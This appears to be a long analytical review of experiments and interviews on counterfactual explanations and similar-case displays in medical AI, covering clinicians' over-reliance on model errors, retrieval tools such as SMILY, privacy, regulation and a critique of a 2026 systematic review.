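A poor match is the only sign in label-restricted images that the model may be wrong. If laypeople were comparing the images, poor matches should have made them less willing to accept the model's answer. Three dermatologists rated how correct and how informative each explanation was. With low-rated similar images, people gained about four points more than with high-rated ones when the model was right, and lost about seven points more when it was wrong. Both differences are the opposite of what greater caution would produce, but neither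 was statistically significant, and the dermatologists often disagreed in their ratings.

Laypeople would understandably miss this, because someone who can't tell a melanoma from a naevus probably can't tell whether two dark, uneven spots resemble each other in ways that matter. They may take the three images as further evidence for the diagnosis.

Physicians should be better at comparing cases, and Xu and colleagues report that they resisted the model's mistakes. Wrong predictions changed the accuracy of their first diagnosis by at most 2.1 points with any display. But accuracy is a poor measure of over-reliance when people are seldom right to begin with. Unaided physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so a physician who copied every wrong answer could lose only about 11.5 points, and less if the photographs the model misdiagnosed were also harder for her. If she first writes "psoriasis"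 for a patient with Lyme disease, then adopts the model's wrong diagnosis of pityriasis rosea, she has relied on the model's error, but her score for that case stays at zero.

Orson Xu attributes the result to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the model against their training. That may happen, but in this experiment their own diagnosis was usually wrong. Counting how often physicians switched to the model's wrong answer would show more directly whether they resisted it.

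The chest X-ray experiment has the same limitation. On the X-rays that the model got wrong, neither its diagnosis nor the examples changed physicians' accuracy much. Solomon and colleagues conclude that clinicians rely on their own expertise when the model is wrong, but also that they trust its predictions too much. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the accuracy figures are not enough to determine which is right. The examples did not help physicians recover the correct diagnosis, even though the second factor in two-factor retrieval was meant to make this possible.

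The examples might fail here because they don't show a physician the correct diagnosis when the model is wrong. Four X-rays with fluid around the lungs can help her see that her patient does not have fluid, but she must then find the right diagnosis among the remaining 13 options.

Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance more directly. For each image, they checked whether the model's estimate was closer to the true age than the clinician's first estimate, and whether the clinician then moved towards the model's estimate. Reliance was appropriate if the clinician moved towards a better estimate or did not move towards a worse one. For example, if the true age is 200 days, the clinician first estimates 180 and the model estimates 195, a second estimate of 190 is appropriate reliance. If the model had estimated 150, moving to 170 would be over-reliance.

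This definition doesn't require deciding how many days off an estimate must be to count as wrong. It also distinguishes a clinician who followed bad advice from one who ignored good advice, even if both end with the same error. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the prototypes (p = 0.3). With the prototypes, clinicians ignored a better estimate more often than they followed a worse one (p = 0.014). The study therefore gives no good evidence that prototypes helped clinicians judge when to follow the model.

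### Showing cases for both answers

A fairer test of comparison would include cases with a different diagnosis. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) did this and left out the model's diagnosis. Ten spine specialists and six orthopaedics residents looked at 18 X-rays and decided whether each showed a fractured vertebra. The program then showed them the two most similar cases whose diagnosis matched their answer and the most similar case with the opposite diagnosis, and they gave a final diagnosis.

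The doctors were right in 78.8% of 288 decisions before they saw the similar cases and 80.9% after (p = 0.53). They changed only 16 decisions, 11 from wrong to right and five from right to wrong. The reported p-value comes from a test for two separate groups, but the same doctors read the same X-rays both times. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur about 21% of the time. This is slightly stronger evidence of a benefit than p = 0.53, but it is still weak.

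After seeing the cases, the doctors changed 11 of their 61 wrong diagnoses and five of their 227 right ones. The cases therefore introduced few errors but also corrected few. One reason may be that two of the three cases supported the doctor's first answer, so a doctor who was wrong saw more evidence for the mistake than against it. Showing equal numbers of supporting and opposing cases might lead doctors to change more diagnoses, both right and wrong.

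Some of the 11 corrections may also have come from looking at the X-ray a second time. The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without similar cases, so it cannot separate the effect of the cases from the effect of a second look.

Cases with the opposite answer can mislead too. One X-ray showed a fracture that is hard to see on plain film, but the most similar cases the program found had no fracture. Another patient had no fracture, but the closest match did. Cabitza and colleagues point out that these mistakes are not equally harmful. A false alarm usually leads to another scan, while a patient with a missed fracture may go untreated.

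According to the paper, this kind of display carries one of the smallest risks of over-reliance, because doctors still have to interpret the image themselves. The experiment had no comparison group that saw a model's diagnosis, so it did not test this claim. Doctors cannot copy a diagnosis that the program doesn't give, but the five changes from right to wrong show that cases alone can mislead them. In the other experiments, most of the improvement came from the diagnosis, so a hospital that hid an accurate one to prevent over-reliance might end up with more errors.

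None of these four experiments showed the model's diagnosis together with similar cases of both that diagnosis and the next most likely one, such as three melanomas and three naevi. Comparing this display with one that shows the diagnosis and only the three melanomas, using the same lesions and the same model, would show whether cases of the second diagnosis help people catch the model's mistakes. The only evidence so far on showing cases of both diagnoses comes from doctors who did not see the model's diagnosis, so it is not known how the choice of cases affects doctors who do see it.

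### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

A clinician who records her own diagnosis first can compare it with the model's answer, and may find it harder to drop her own view without a reason. Xu and colleagues compared this order with one in which a second group saw the model's answer at the start. They then hid the answer from that group and asked them to reconsider, so that both groups had two attempts.

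Final accuracy was about the same whether participants decided first or saw the model's answer first. Laypeople who decided first were 0.5 points more accurate (95% interval −1.7 to +2.6), and physicians who decided first were 2.0 points less accurate (−9.1 to +5.0). According to the preprint's abstract, both groups did worse on the model's mistakes when they saw its answer first. This is compatible with similar overall accuracy because the model was wrong on only two of the laypeople's 12 images, so a 10-point difference on those two would change their overall accuracy by only 1.7 points.

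The supplement reports the share of participants whom the researchers call deferential, meaning that they were right only on images that the model also got right. Among laypeople who saw similar images, this share was 9.8 percentage points lower when they decided first, with an interval from 20.3 points lower to 0.7 higher. That result is inconclusive by itself, but the share was also 7 to 10 points lower in each of the three separate groups who saw the other displays. Combining the four as independent results gives a reduction of about nine points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 15. This is reasonable evidence that deciding first makes laypeople somewhat less likely to go along with a model's mistakes.

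For physicians, the results varied more between displays, and the combined interval would include no effect. Physicians' low accuracy also makes the measure almost useless. A physician who ignored the model completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of misdiagnosing every one of the two or three cases that the model got wrong, and the study would then count her as deferential.

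The experiments are also hard to compare because they showed information in different orders. In Solomon and colleagues' study, physicians saw the diagnosis and examples together with the X-ray, while in Cabitza and colleagues' study, orthopaedists had to commit to an answer before seeing the similar cases. If the orthopaedists seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one, that may be because they saw cases for both answers, because they saw no diagnosis, or because they had already decided.

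Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians decide first. They found no sign that this reduces final accuracy, though the interval for physicians is wide enough to include a loss of nine points. In a clinic, this would add a step for every patient, including the many whose diagnosis is obvious. The researchers also suggest showing similar cases mainly when the clinician and the model disagree. This would save time and present the cases when they might change a decision, but a clinician who agreed with a wrong answer would get no warning.

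### Experience and individual differences

Xu and colleagues' results do not establish that experts can use similar images safely and laypeople cannot. On the model's mistakes, the laypeople lost 17 points of accuracy and the physicians almost none. But the laypeople chose between two answers and were right 70% of the time unaided, so they had much more accuracy to lose than the physicians, who had hundreds of possible answers and little to lose. Xu and colleagues say that the two studies are not directly comparable.

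The researchers recruited the medical students to address this and gave them the same task as the physicians. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (p = 0.005). They take this as evidence that knowledge protects people from the model's errors.

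However, differences in knowledge would produce the same pattern even if nobody looked at the model's answers. Participants avoid the label "deferential" if they get just one of the model's wrong cases right, and those who know more dermatology are more likely to do so. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople had been less accurate before they saw the model's answer (65.8%, against 72.5% for the rest). People who were already wrong on the two images that the model got wrong had lower initial scores and were more likely to be classed as deferential. The gap of 6.7 points is less than one image out of 12. Weaker diagnosticians may well be easier to mislead, but a better test would measure their skill on a separate set of images.

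The other experiments do not show a consistent effect of experience. On X-rays that the model got right, physicians in Solomon and colleagues' study with less than 11 years in practice were right about 70% of the time with the confirmed examples, and those with more experience were right about 65% of the time. The more experienced group had only 24 physicians, so the five-point gap is weak evidence of a difference.

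Among the orthopaedists, six of the ten specialists improved after seeing similar cases, but none of the six residents did. The residents had been more accurate at first (83%, against 76%), perhaps because they took the test more seriously, and they spent about 15% longer on it. Yet they rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did (p = 0.010). A hospital that chose its software by asking users what they found helpful would have been guided by the residents, who did not improve.

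Opinions were a better guide in the ultrasound study, where clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to be those whose errors had fallen (r = −0.74, p = 0.014). But they gave this opinion after using the prototypes, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would improve.

With the prototypes, errors fell for six of the ten clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's estimates fell within the model's suggested range for 49% of images without the prototypes and 98% with them, and her error fell by 7.1 days. For another, the share dropped from 97% to 69%, and her error rose by 4.4 days. She wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, those who followed it more tended to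 improve, whether or not they had learned anything from the prototypes.

One sonographer said the comparison was difficult because the program sometimes matched the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead, while the head in the test image was in a different position. Sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring its head and checking the result against a growth chart, so a display of similar-looking patches did not fit their usual method. Nicolson and colleagues suggest linking explanations to the guidelines clinicians already use, or training clinicians to read the display. Either might help the four who did worse. The study tested only people's first encounter with the prototypes, and a sonographer who used them every day for a year might respond quite differently.

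## Interviews with clinicians and use in hospitals

The sonographers who struggled to match patches of skull could not tell the program which features to compare. Pathologists asked for that kind of control while a Google team was designing SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), which finds tissue images resembling a patient's biopsy.

### Letting pathologists steer the search

For *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), Cai, Reif and colleagues worked with three pathologists for several months before testing SMILY with 12 others. The three wanted to choose what counted as similar, because a feature such as inflammation might matter at one moment and be a distraction the next. To avoid missing a diagnosis, they also wanted to see the closest matches from each plausible one, which label-restricted retrieval can't show. One pathologist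 called this a safety net for asking "what else could this look like?"

The team added three controls. A pathologist can draw a box around part of the image, and the program searches for matches to that part alone. She can mark results that look right, and the program searches for more like them. She can also move a slider to see results with more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands, which help distinguish a more severe grade of prostate cancer from a milder one.

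To make the sliders, two pathologists marked which features were present in 100 images. For each feature, a simple classifier found the direction *v* that separates the embeddings of images with the feature from those without it. If *q* is the embedding of the patient's image and the slider is at 0.5, the program looks for the images nearest to

*q′* = *q* + 0.5*v*

About 20 labelled images were enough to find a direction close to the one found with the full set. A direction can also capture unintended features. When set to its maximum, the slider for fused glands returned some harmless connective tissue containing small dots that looked like fused glands.

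The controls changed the results as intended. Pathologists used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly the desired feature was present, without knowing which results came from a refined search. Their average rating rose from 2.8 to 5.3 with the box, from 2.8 to 4.6 with marked examples and from 2.6 to 5.4 with the sliders.

In the main test, each of the 12 pathologists read six prostate images, three with the controls and three with an ordinary ranked list of similar images. All 12 preferred the version with the controls.

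| Average rating (1 to 7) | Ranked list | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust: the system is capable | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust: the system is benevolent | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Would continue using it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.55), and neither did the pathologists' confidence in their diagnoses. The abstract reports a preference "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", but the study had only 36 readings with each version. If pathologists were right about half the time, the difference would have had to be about 33 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers had also picked images on which pathologists had previously disagreed, which makes the correct answers less certain. They say that finding a subtle difference would take a full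 clinical trial.

Some pathologists used the search to test their own diagnosis and felt reassured when more and more of the results had the diagnosis they suspected. This reassurance is partly circular when they have marked examples, because the program then averages the embeddings of the marked images and drops the patient's image from the search. A pathologist who suspects grade 4 cancer and marks two grade 4 images will probably get more grade 4 images, because they resemble the two she marked. Cai and colleagues found no evidence of worse decisions, but they warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

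Pathologists could also use the controls to find the program's mistakes. One pathologist kept getting images of a precancerous change and began to doubt his own reading. Pathologists in this position removed the part of the image they thought had caused the odd results and searched again. If those results disappeared, the program had probably responded to something irrelevant. An ordinary similar-case display doesn't let clinicians run this check.

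### What pathologists ask about a model

*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI model's predictions for prostate cancer. Unlike SMILY, this model gives a diagnosis. The pathologists wanted to know the model's overall strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view" and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this with what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek. Counterfactuals and similar cases cannot supply most of this information, because they concern one patient at a time.

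*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of slides meant to answer pathologists' questions about an AI model. Pathologists wanted to know who had labelled the training images, whether the model tended to grade cancers too severely, and how well it coped with difficult material such as crushed tissue. At first the developers could not answer the last question, because nobody had labelled which images showed crushed tissue. Ordinary accuracy figures were also little help, because a pathologist who doesn't know how often she errs on a type of case can't tell whether the model would do better.

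The team compared the model's errors with those of general pathologists and used the results to write advice. If a pathologist was unsure whether a cancer belonged in grade group 1 or the more serious group 2, and the model assigned it to group 1, she should consider the model's answer carefully, because pathologists tended to grade such cancers too high. Twenty pathologists received slides containing this advice before an eight-week study, and in their feedback they said it was the most useful part. With the model's help, they agreed more often with specialists and worked faster. The case study does not separate the effect of the slides from that of the model, so the only evidence that the advice helped is the pathologists' own opinion.

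### Easy to understand, easy to skip

Two studies by one team asked prescribers about both counterfactuals and similar cases. In one of them, *Explainable recommendation* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2021), 16 participants thought aloud while using an AI system's recommendations. The participants were physicians and pharmacists working in oncology, according to the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024). They saw five types of explanation: the factors behind one recommendation, the model's general logic, a counterfactual, similar examples and a confidence score.

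The participants generally liked having explanations but often skipped them. Some had no interest in understanding the recommendation, some did not want the delay, and some found the explanation redundant, complex or irrelevant. Others misunderstood the explanations or used them only to confirm what they already thought. In later design sessions with eight participants, the team developed ideas for addressing these problems, such as asking prescribers to confirm a decision before it takes effect, although this would slow everyone down, including those who skipped explanations to save time.

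The later study, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues' *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, involved 41 medical practitioners and recommendations about chemotherapy prescriptions. According to a summary by King's College London, practitioners saw correct and incorrect recommendations with no explanation or with one of four types, this time without the confidence score. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that practitioners found similar examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other types. Explanations also made practitioners more inclined to accept a recommendation, but did not help them recognise the incorrect ones.

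Explanations that were easy to understand therefore did not protect prescribers from bad advice. They could even make the problem worse if prescribers mistake understanding a recommendation for having checked it. Several practitioners also said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some decisions took so much effort to understand.

### Doubts about counterfactuals

Clinicians don't always find counterfactuals easy. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from general practice to surgery. The clinicians saw a simple example with three kinds of explanation: scores for how much each factor contributed, a counterfactual and a set of rules. Most preferred the scores, which they could take in at a glance, although one wondered, "is it really then that simple?" Two said they already knew this format and might be biased towards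 it.

The clinicians thought counterfactuals took longer to understand but gave more insight. Their objections were similar to the technical ones. A change to a patient's data that changes the model's prediction may not change her health. One clinician felt that a counterfactual drew attention away from the patient to hypothetical patients, and asked why the program had picked that counterfactual out of so many possible ones. The choice usually depends on how the developers decided to measure the distance between cases, and that explanation is unlikely to satisfy a doctor.

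Röber and colleagues also describe interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues with ten clinicians who had doubts about similar cases. The clinicians said that the usefulness of these cases depended on how developers defined "similar", and that patients who seemed alike could have very different outcomes. The pathologists who used SMILY also raised the problem of defining similarity, but they could compare two images and judge the match themselves. It is much harder to tell whether two sets of laboratory results are alike in the ways that matter, so similar cases may suit images better than patient records.

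Mozolewski and colleagues showed their counterfactual heart tracings (ECGs) to three practitioners, whose experience ranged from 3 to more than 40 years. All three preferred seeing one counterfactual, with the important parts highlighted, to seeing several at once. Their preference conflicts with the technical argument for showing several, which is that one counterfactual reveals only part of what a model depends on. The interviews suggest a compromise in which the clinician chooses which alternative diagnosis to see.

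The practitioners also expected the changes to appear where medical knowledge would predict them. An ECG records the heart from 12 viewpoints, called leads, and a heart attack in one region should mainly affect the leads that face it. The practitioners were concerned when a counterfactual changed other leads, but they acknowledged that some unexpected changes pointed to subtle features they might have overlooked. A surprising counterfactual can thus mean that the model has made an error or that the doctor has missed something, and the doctor cannot tell which from the picture alone.

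*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose which part of the heart to change in a patient's MRI scan. The program replaces that part, either a chamber or the muscle around it, with the same part from another patient. If the model's prediction changes, the new image is a counterfactual. The team tried this on a model that predicts high blood pressure, using 100 patients and every combination of three parts, and showed the program to a paediatric cardiologist and a data scientist.

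Both found it easier to reason about chambers and muscle than about a heat map. Replacing the muscle of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, never changed the prediction in 3,318 attempts, even though doctors look for thickening of that muscle when they assess severe high blood pressure. The cardiologist pointed out that the muscle encloses the chamber, so "you can't change one without the other". Some of the recombined hearts could not exist in a real person.

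The other results suggest that the model did not ignore the muscle. Replacing the right ventricle's cavity alone changed the prediction in 14.9% of attempts, and replacing the muscle as well raised this to 23.0%. The increase might come from the muscle itself or from the mismatched edges that the replacement left. A cardiologist who saw only the result for muscle alone could easily and wrongly conclude that the model ignored it.

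### When clinicians care more about accuracy

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units. They showed the clinicians alerts that a patient might deteriorate, each with the three factors that had contributed most. Two explanation methods sometimes gave different factors for the same alert. Most clinicians did not mind, provided the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. They thought explanations would help most with complex patients, inexperienced staff and tools new to a unit.

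All the alerts in the interviews were correct, so the clinicians never had to use an explanation to recognise a false alert. Disagreement between two explanations might matter more when an alert is false. None of the 14 clinicians had used an AI-driven decision-support tool at work, and three still charted patients on paper, so their answers are predictions about their own behaviour. The interviews did not include counterfactuals or similar cases.

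Twelve of the 14 said that they would trust a tool more if it agreed with their own thinking. This preference is understandable, but it is a poor guide to designing an aid that catches mistakes. When a doctor and a model make the same error, an explanation that matches the doctor's reasoning will reinforce that error. An explanation that exposes the error may seem confusing or irrelevant to the doctor, who would probably rate it poorly in an interview.

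### Tools on the market

Some similar-case tools have reached the market, especially in dermatology. In *Explainable AI in Dermatology*, Lenoir, Ferrera and colleagues compare seven devices and platforms that offer some kind of explanation. DermEngine Visual Search, part of a commercial platform, finds images that resemble a magnified photograph of a lesion. Another commercial system, which photographs the whole body in three dimensions, also includes reasoning from earlier cases. The paper lists none of the seven as offering counterfactuals.

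Buyers may find it hard to learn what regulators have checked. Lenoir and colleagues found no clear public record of the regulatory status of DermEngine's visual search. Two of the other products are certified medical devices in Europe, but public documents do not specify how far the certification covers their explanations. Hospitals should therefore not assume that someone has tested an approved product's heat maps or similar cases.

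In radiology, contextflow marketed an image-retrieval system in Europe as SEARCH Lung CT, with the CE mark that medical devices need for sale there. Spada and colleagues therefore overstate when they write that no commercial image-retrieval system exists for clinical use and that the few prototypes remain in academic settings. Their own table of examples includes studies of contextflow's lung CT tool and of Siemens Healthineers' Similar Patient Search. But a CE mark doesn't show how many hospitals use a product, and the wider point that few radiologists have access to such a search may well be right. In a 2024 survey that Spada and colleagues cite, 48% of European radiologists said they used AI, mostly for detecting, classifying and reporting findings.

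Search tools for pathology include SMILY and Yottixel, which searches large archives of tissue slides. Both have shown that such searches are feasible, but according to Spada and colleagues, no such tool is in widespread diagnostic use.

Evidence from patients is even scarcer. Lenoir and colleagues list insufficient prospective validation (testing on new patients as they arrive) as a limitation of the dermatology tools. Spada and colleagues outline four stages of future work, with prospective studies in several hospitals in the third, after better archives and links to hospital systems. Neither publication cites a prospective study that compared patients' outcomes with and without counterfactual explanations or similar-case displays.

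### What a hospital would have to maintain

A hospital that wants to search its own scans for similar cases needs verified diagnoses as well as a good embedding. A scan enters the archive on the day of the examination, but the biopsy result that settles the diagnosis may arrive weeks later and be stored in another department's system. Someone has to link the two and correct the label if the first report was wrong. Spada and colleagues list the lack of archives with verified diagnoses among the main reasons radiologists do not use these searches more.

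The archive needs continued work after it is ready. New scanners produce images that look different, and specialists revise the names and grades of diseases. If the developers replace the network that makes the embeddings, they have to process every archived image again, because distances between old and new embeddings are meaningless. For an archive the size of contextflow's, that means processing billions of patches. The hospital would then need to recheck the search, since the same scan might bring up different cases.

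Radiologists store and view scans in a system called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system). It normally lets them search only by words in the reports, which may omit the feature they are looking for. A similarity search in a separate program would require the radiologist to find the scan again, export it and wait. A button in the PACS viewer that opens the search avoids these steps, but it also makes it easy to open the search for cases that don't need it.

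Even a well-integrated search takes time. In the SMILY study, each round of marking examples took a median of 86 seconds, and a run of several rounds took 139 seconds. A pathologist who did a run of several rounds for each of ten patients a day would spend about 23 minutes searching. Slider adjustments took a median of 15 seconds each, which suggests that the design of the controls matters as much as the speed of the search. The time might still be well spent on a difficult case if the search replaced checking a textbook or asking for a second opinion.

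### Other patients' images

A similar-case display shows one patient's images during another patient's care. Removing names and dates of birth reduces but does not eliminate the risk that someone will recognise the first patient. Spada and colleagues warn that a rare finding, unusual anatomy and a series of scans over time can together identify a person, particularly in a small group of patients. If a regional hospital has treated only two people with a certain tumour of the eye socket, a nurse who remembers one of them may recognise the case from the diagnosis alone.

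Reminders are also most useful for rare diseases, so a hospital can't solve the problem by leaving them out. Pooling cases from many hospitals makes each patient harder to identify, but requires those hospitals to share images. Federated learning lets hospitals train a network together without sharing their scans. However, it does not by itself let a radiologist at one hospital view scans from another, and Spada and colleagues note that attackers may be able to reconstruct images from the updates that hospitals exchange during training.

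Removing dates can also destroy medical information. If the software has deleted the scan dates, a radiologist can't tell a tumour that doubled in size in two months from one that took five years. The software can instead keep the intervals, for example by labelling the scans "day 0" and "day 60". This preserves the record of how the disease progressed, but a distinctive sequence of scans can still help to identify the patient.

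Counterfactuals built from other patients' data, such as the heart tracings and the recombined hearts, also raise the concern of revealing information about those patients. A sentence that gives only a changed laboratory value reveals much less about anyone else.

### What US and European rules require

US law gives some software a reason to show the basis of its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

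- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or signal.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
- It lets her review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that searches for similar X-rays fails the first condition because it analyses an image, however clearly it presents the cases. A classifier that explains its answer with counterfactual images fails for the same reason. Spada and colleagues say it is unclear how US and European rules apply to image search, because those rules were written mainly for tools with a yes-or-no output. In the United States, the harder question is how to evaluate an image search tool. A regulator can count a classifier's wrong diagnoses,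 but there is no agreed way to score a page of eight cases when three are relevant.

Counterfactual explanations and similar cases could matter more for software that uses only patient records. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends explaining in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how it performed in validation. It also recommends showing which patient information the software used and what was missing. A counterfactual explanation, such as a statement that the risk would fall to 50% if lactate were 2.0, covers very little of this. Similar cases show the basis of a recommendation only if the software used them to produce it, which is usually not true of cases added afterwards. Neither aid would be enough without the other information the FDA recommends.

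The EU's AI Act treats medical AI as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. Such a system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations. The people who oversee it must be able to override it and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for a separate list of uses that doesn't cover medical devices in general.

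The Act does not require counterfactuals or similar cases. Manufacturers could offer either to help doctors interpret an output. But much of what the Act requires in the instructions is what the pathologists in *Hello AI* asked for, and a few pages of text can provide it. The duty concerning automation bias is harder to meet with these aids. A manufacturer who cited a label-restricted display as a safeguard would have to explain why Xu and colleagues found no sign that such displays helped laypeople resist a model's mistakes.

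## What systematic reviews conclude

A manufacturer looking for evidence that a display reduces automation bias would probably start with a systematic review, in which researchers search the literature by a stated method, then grade and summarise what they find. The most relevant one, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, appeared in May 2026. It concludes that example-based methods, which include counterfactuals and similar cases, gave "the most consistently positive results". The underlying studies support this conclusion much less well than the wording suggests.

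### How the 2026 review searched and graded

The reviewers searched five databases up to 17 November 2025 and found 5,687 different records. After screening titles and abstracts, they kept 247. They then excluded 90 papers because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations and 73 because they did not concern medical images. The final review included 51 studies. The reviewers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help screen papers and extract data, and people checked every included study.

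The search combined words for doctors, explainability and AI with words for surveys or questionnaires. Such a search is better at finding studies of opinion than experiments that only score diagnoses. It is also likely to miss tools for searching similar scans, because their developers seldom call them explanations. The 51 include none of the reader studies of similar-case search in orbital or lung scans. Singla and colleagues' survey of radiology residents is also missing, although it seems to meet the criteria.

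The reviewers graded each study's risk of bias using a checklist with five criteria for each type of study. Studies that met four or five criteria were low-risk, those that met three were moderate-risk, and those that met fewer were high-risk. Whatever its score, a study with fewer than 10 clinicians was rated high-risk, and one with 10 to 19 was rated moderate-risk at best. The median study had 10 clinicians. The review lists 31 studies as high-risk, 13 as moderate and eight as low, which adds up to 52 instead of 51.

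The adjustment guards against drawing conclusions from two or three people's opinions, but the number of clinicians affects a study's precision more than its bias. A study in which eight radiologists each read 200 scans in random order could provide better evidence about diagnosis than a large survey. One of the eight low-risk studies surveyed 97 clinicians about their opinions of heat maps but did not test whether the maps changed their diagnoses.

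### Eleven studies of several different aids

Of the 51 studies, 37 used heat maps or other methods that score parts of the input, and 11 used example-based methods. The review's table of methods lists five studies with counterfactuals, two with influence functions, two with ProtoPNet and one with a related kind of prototype. The table has no row for similar-case displays, although the text classifies the experiment by Cabitza and colleagues as example-based.

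The reviewers base their argument for example-based methods on three studies. GANterfactual used altered X-rays, an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues on vertebral fractures used real cases without a model's diagnosis, and a later study by Cabitza's team showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The reviewers suggest that all three methods work by making clinicians compare alternatives. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the displays differ, so a good result for one is weak evidence for the others.

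The review also puts an unfavourable result in the wrong group. Gallée and colleagues found that attribute scores and prototypes made six clinicians more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones. The review's table classes the prototypes as example-based, but its text cites the study as evidence against heat maps and similar methods. If the study were counted with the example-based methods, their results would look less consistent.

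Several of the better studies also put heat maps to a stricter test, comparing a model's prediction alone with the same prediction plus a heat map. They found little or no benefit from the map. Neither GANterfactual nor Cabitza and colleagues' experiment had a condition that showed only the model's answer, so neither could show whether its explanations added anything to that answer.

Only four of the 51 studies took place in live or nearly live clinical settings, and none of the four tested counterfactuals or similar cases. According to the review, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw a model's COVID-19 predictions with heat maps. Another study, at three centres, found that diagnosis improved with heat maps of the neck arteries.

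### The strongest study had almost no clinicians

The reviewers acknowledge that the participants in GANterfactual, the strongest study in their review, were not experts. They included it even though they excluded 90 other papers for not involving health professionals. They report 1 to 118 clinicians per study and 861 in total, and these figures appear to count all 118 GANterfactual participants as clinicians. Only eight of those participants had experience in health care. If the reviewers had counted only those eight, the study would have been high-risk instead of low-risk under their own rule.

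The review overstates the results of the experiment by Mertes and colleagues. It reports that counterfactuals did significantly better than both kinds of heat map on every measure, including trust, but the experiment found no significant gain in trust over LIME heat maps. The review also counts the experiment among those that asked clinicians to compare explanation methods, although each participant saw only one method.

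Apart from GANterfactual, only one study that the table lists as example-based is low-risk. It tested how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output and found that they often understood less than they thought.

### A gain that was not significant

The reviewers describe the rise in accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% in Cabitza and colleagues' experiment as significant. The original paper reports that it was not significant, and its abstract says that the similar cases "did not notably enhance" accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues estimated that a study would need about 6,000 decisions to detect such a small effect, and their experiment had 288.

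The mistake may come from another figure in the paper, called Technology Impact, which compares the chance of a correct decision with and without support. The paper describes this figure as significantly positive, which is hard to reconcile with its own counts. The doctors were right in 227 of 288 decisions before they saw the cases and 233 after, so the odds ratio is

(233/55) / (227/61) = 1.14

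If the two rounds were independent samples, the 95% interval would run from about 0.76 to 1.71, which includes 1 (no effect). The 16 decisions that changed are also consistent with no effect when counted alone.

The review counts the same experiment as one of only two that showed an improvement in safety. The other is the later study by Cabitza's team, which had ten clinicians. But the doctors in the first experiment saw no diagnosis from a model, so it did not test whether they would resist one. The reviewers also say that the display improved accuracy without making doctors complacent, whereas the experiment's own paper describes about a third of the changed decisions as a form of automation bias.

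### Why counting positive studies misleads

For each outcome, the reviewers counted how many of the studies that measured it explicitly had found a positive effect.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Clinicians' preference | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
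| Safety, including resistance to wrong answers | 6 | 2 (33%) |

These counts combine all types of explanation, so they cannot show that one type is better than another. They do suggest that clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor guide to safety, as the reviewers emphasise.

The 68% for diagnostic decisions depends on what each study compared, because the reviewers accepted comparisons with either AI without an explanation or no AI at all. In one of their main examples, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The reviewers cite the whole rise to 88.5% as a positive effect, although they note elsewhere that the gain from the heat map was not significant.

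Xu and colleagues' experiments would have raised the same problem, but *Nature Medicine* published them after the reviewers' search ended. Primary care physicians did much better with similar images than with no AI, but no better than with the model's diagnosis alone. A reviewer could count this as a positive result or as no benefit, depending on which comparison they used.

Small samples make the counts even less reliable. If an aid raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, and ten studies each test it with 100 independent readings per condition, each study has about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant gain. A typical count would then be three positive studies and seven that found no significant gain. Pooling all the readings would almost certainly reveal the benefit.

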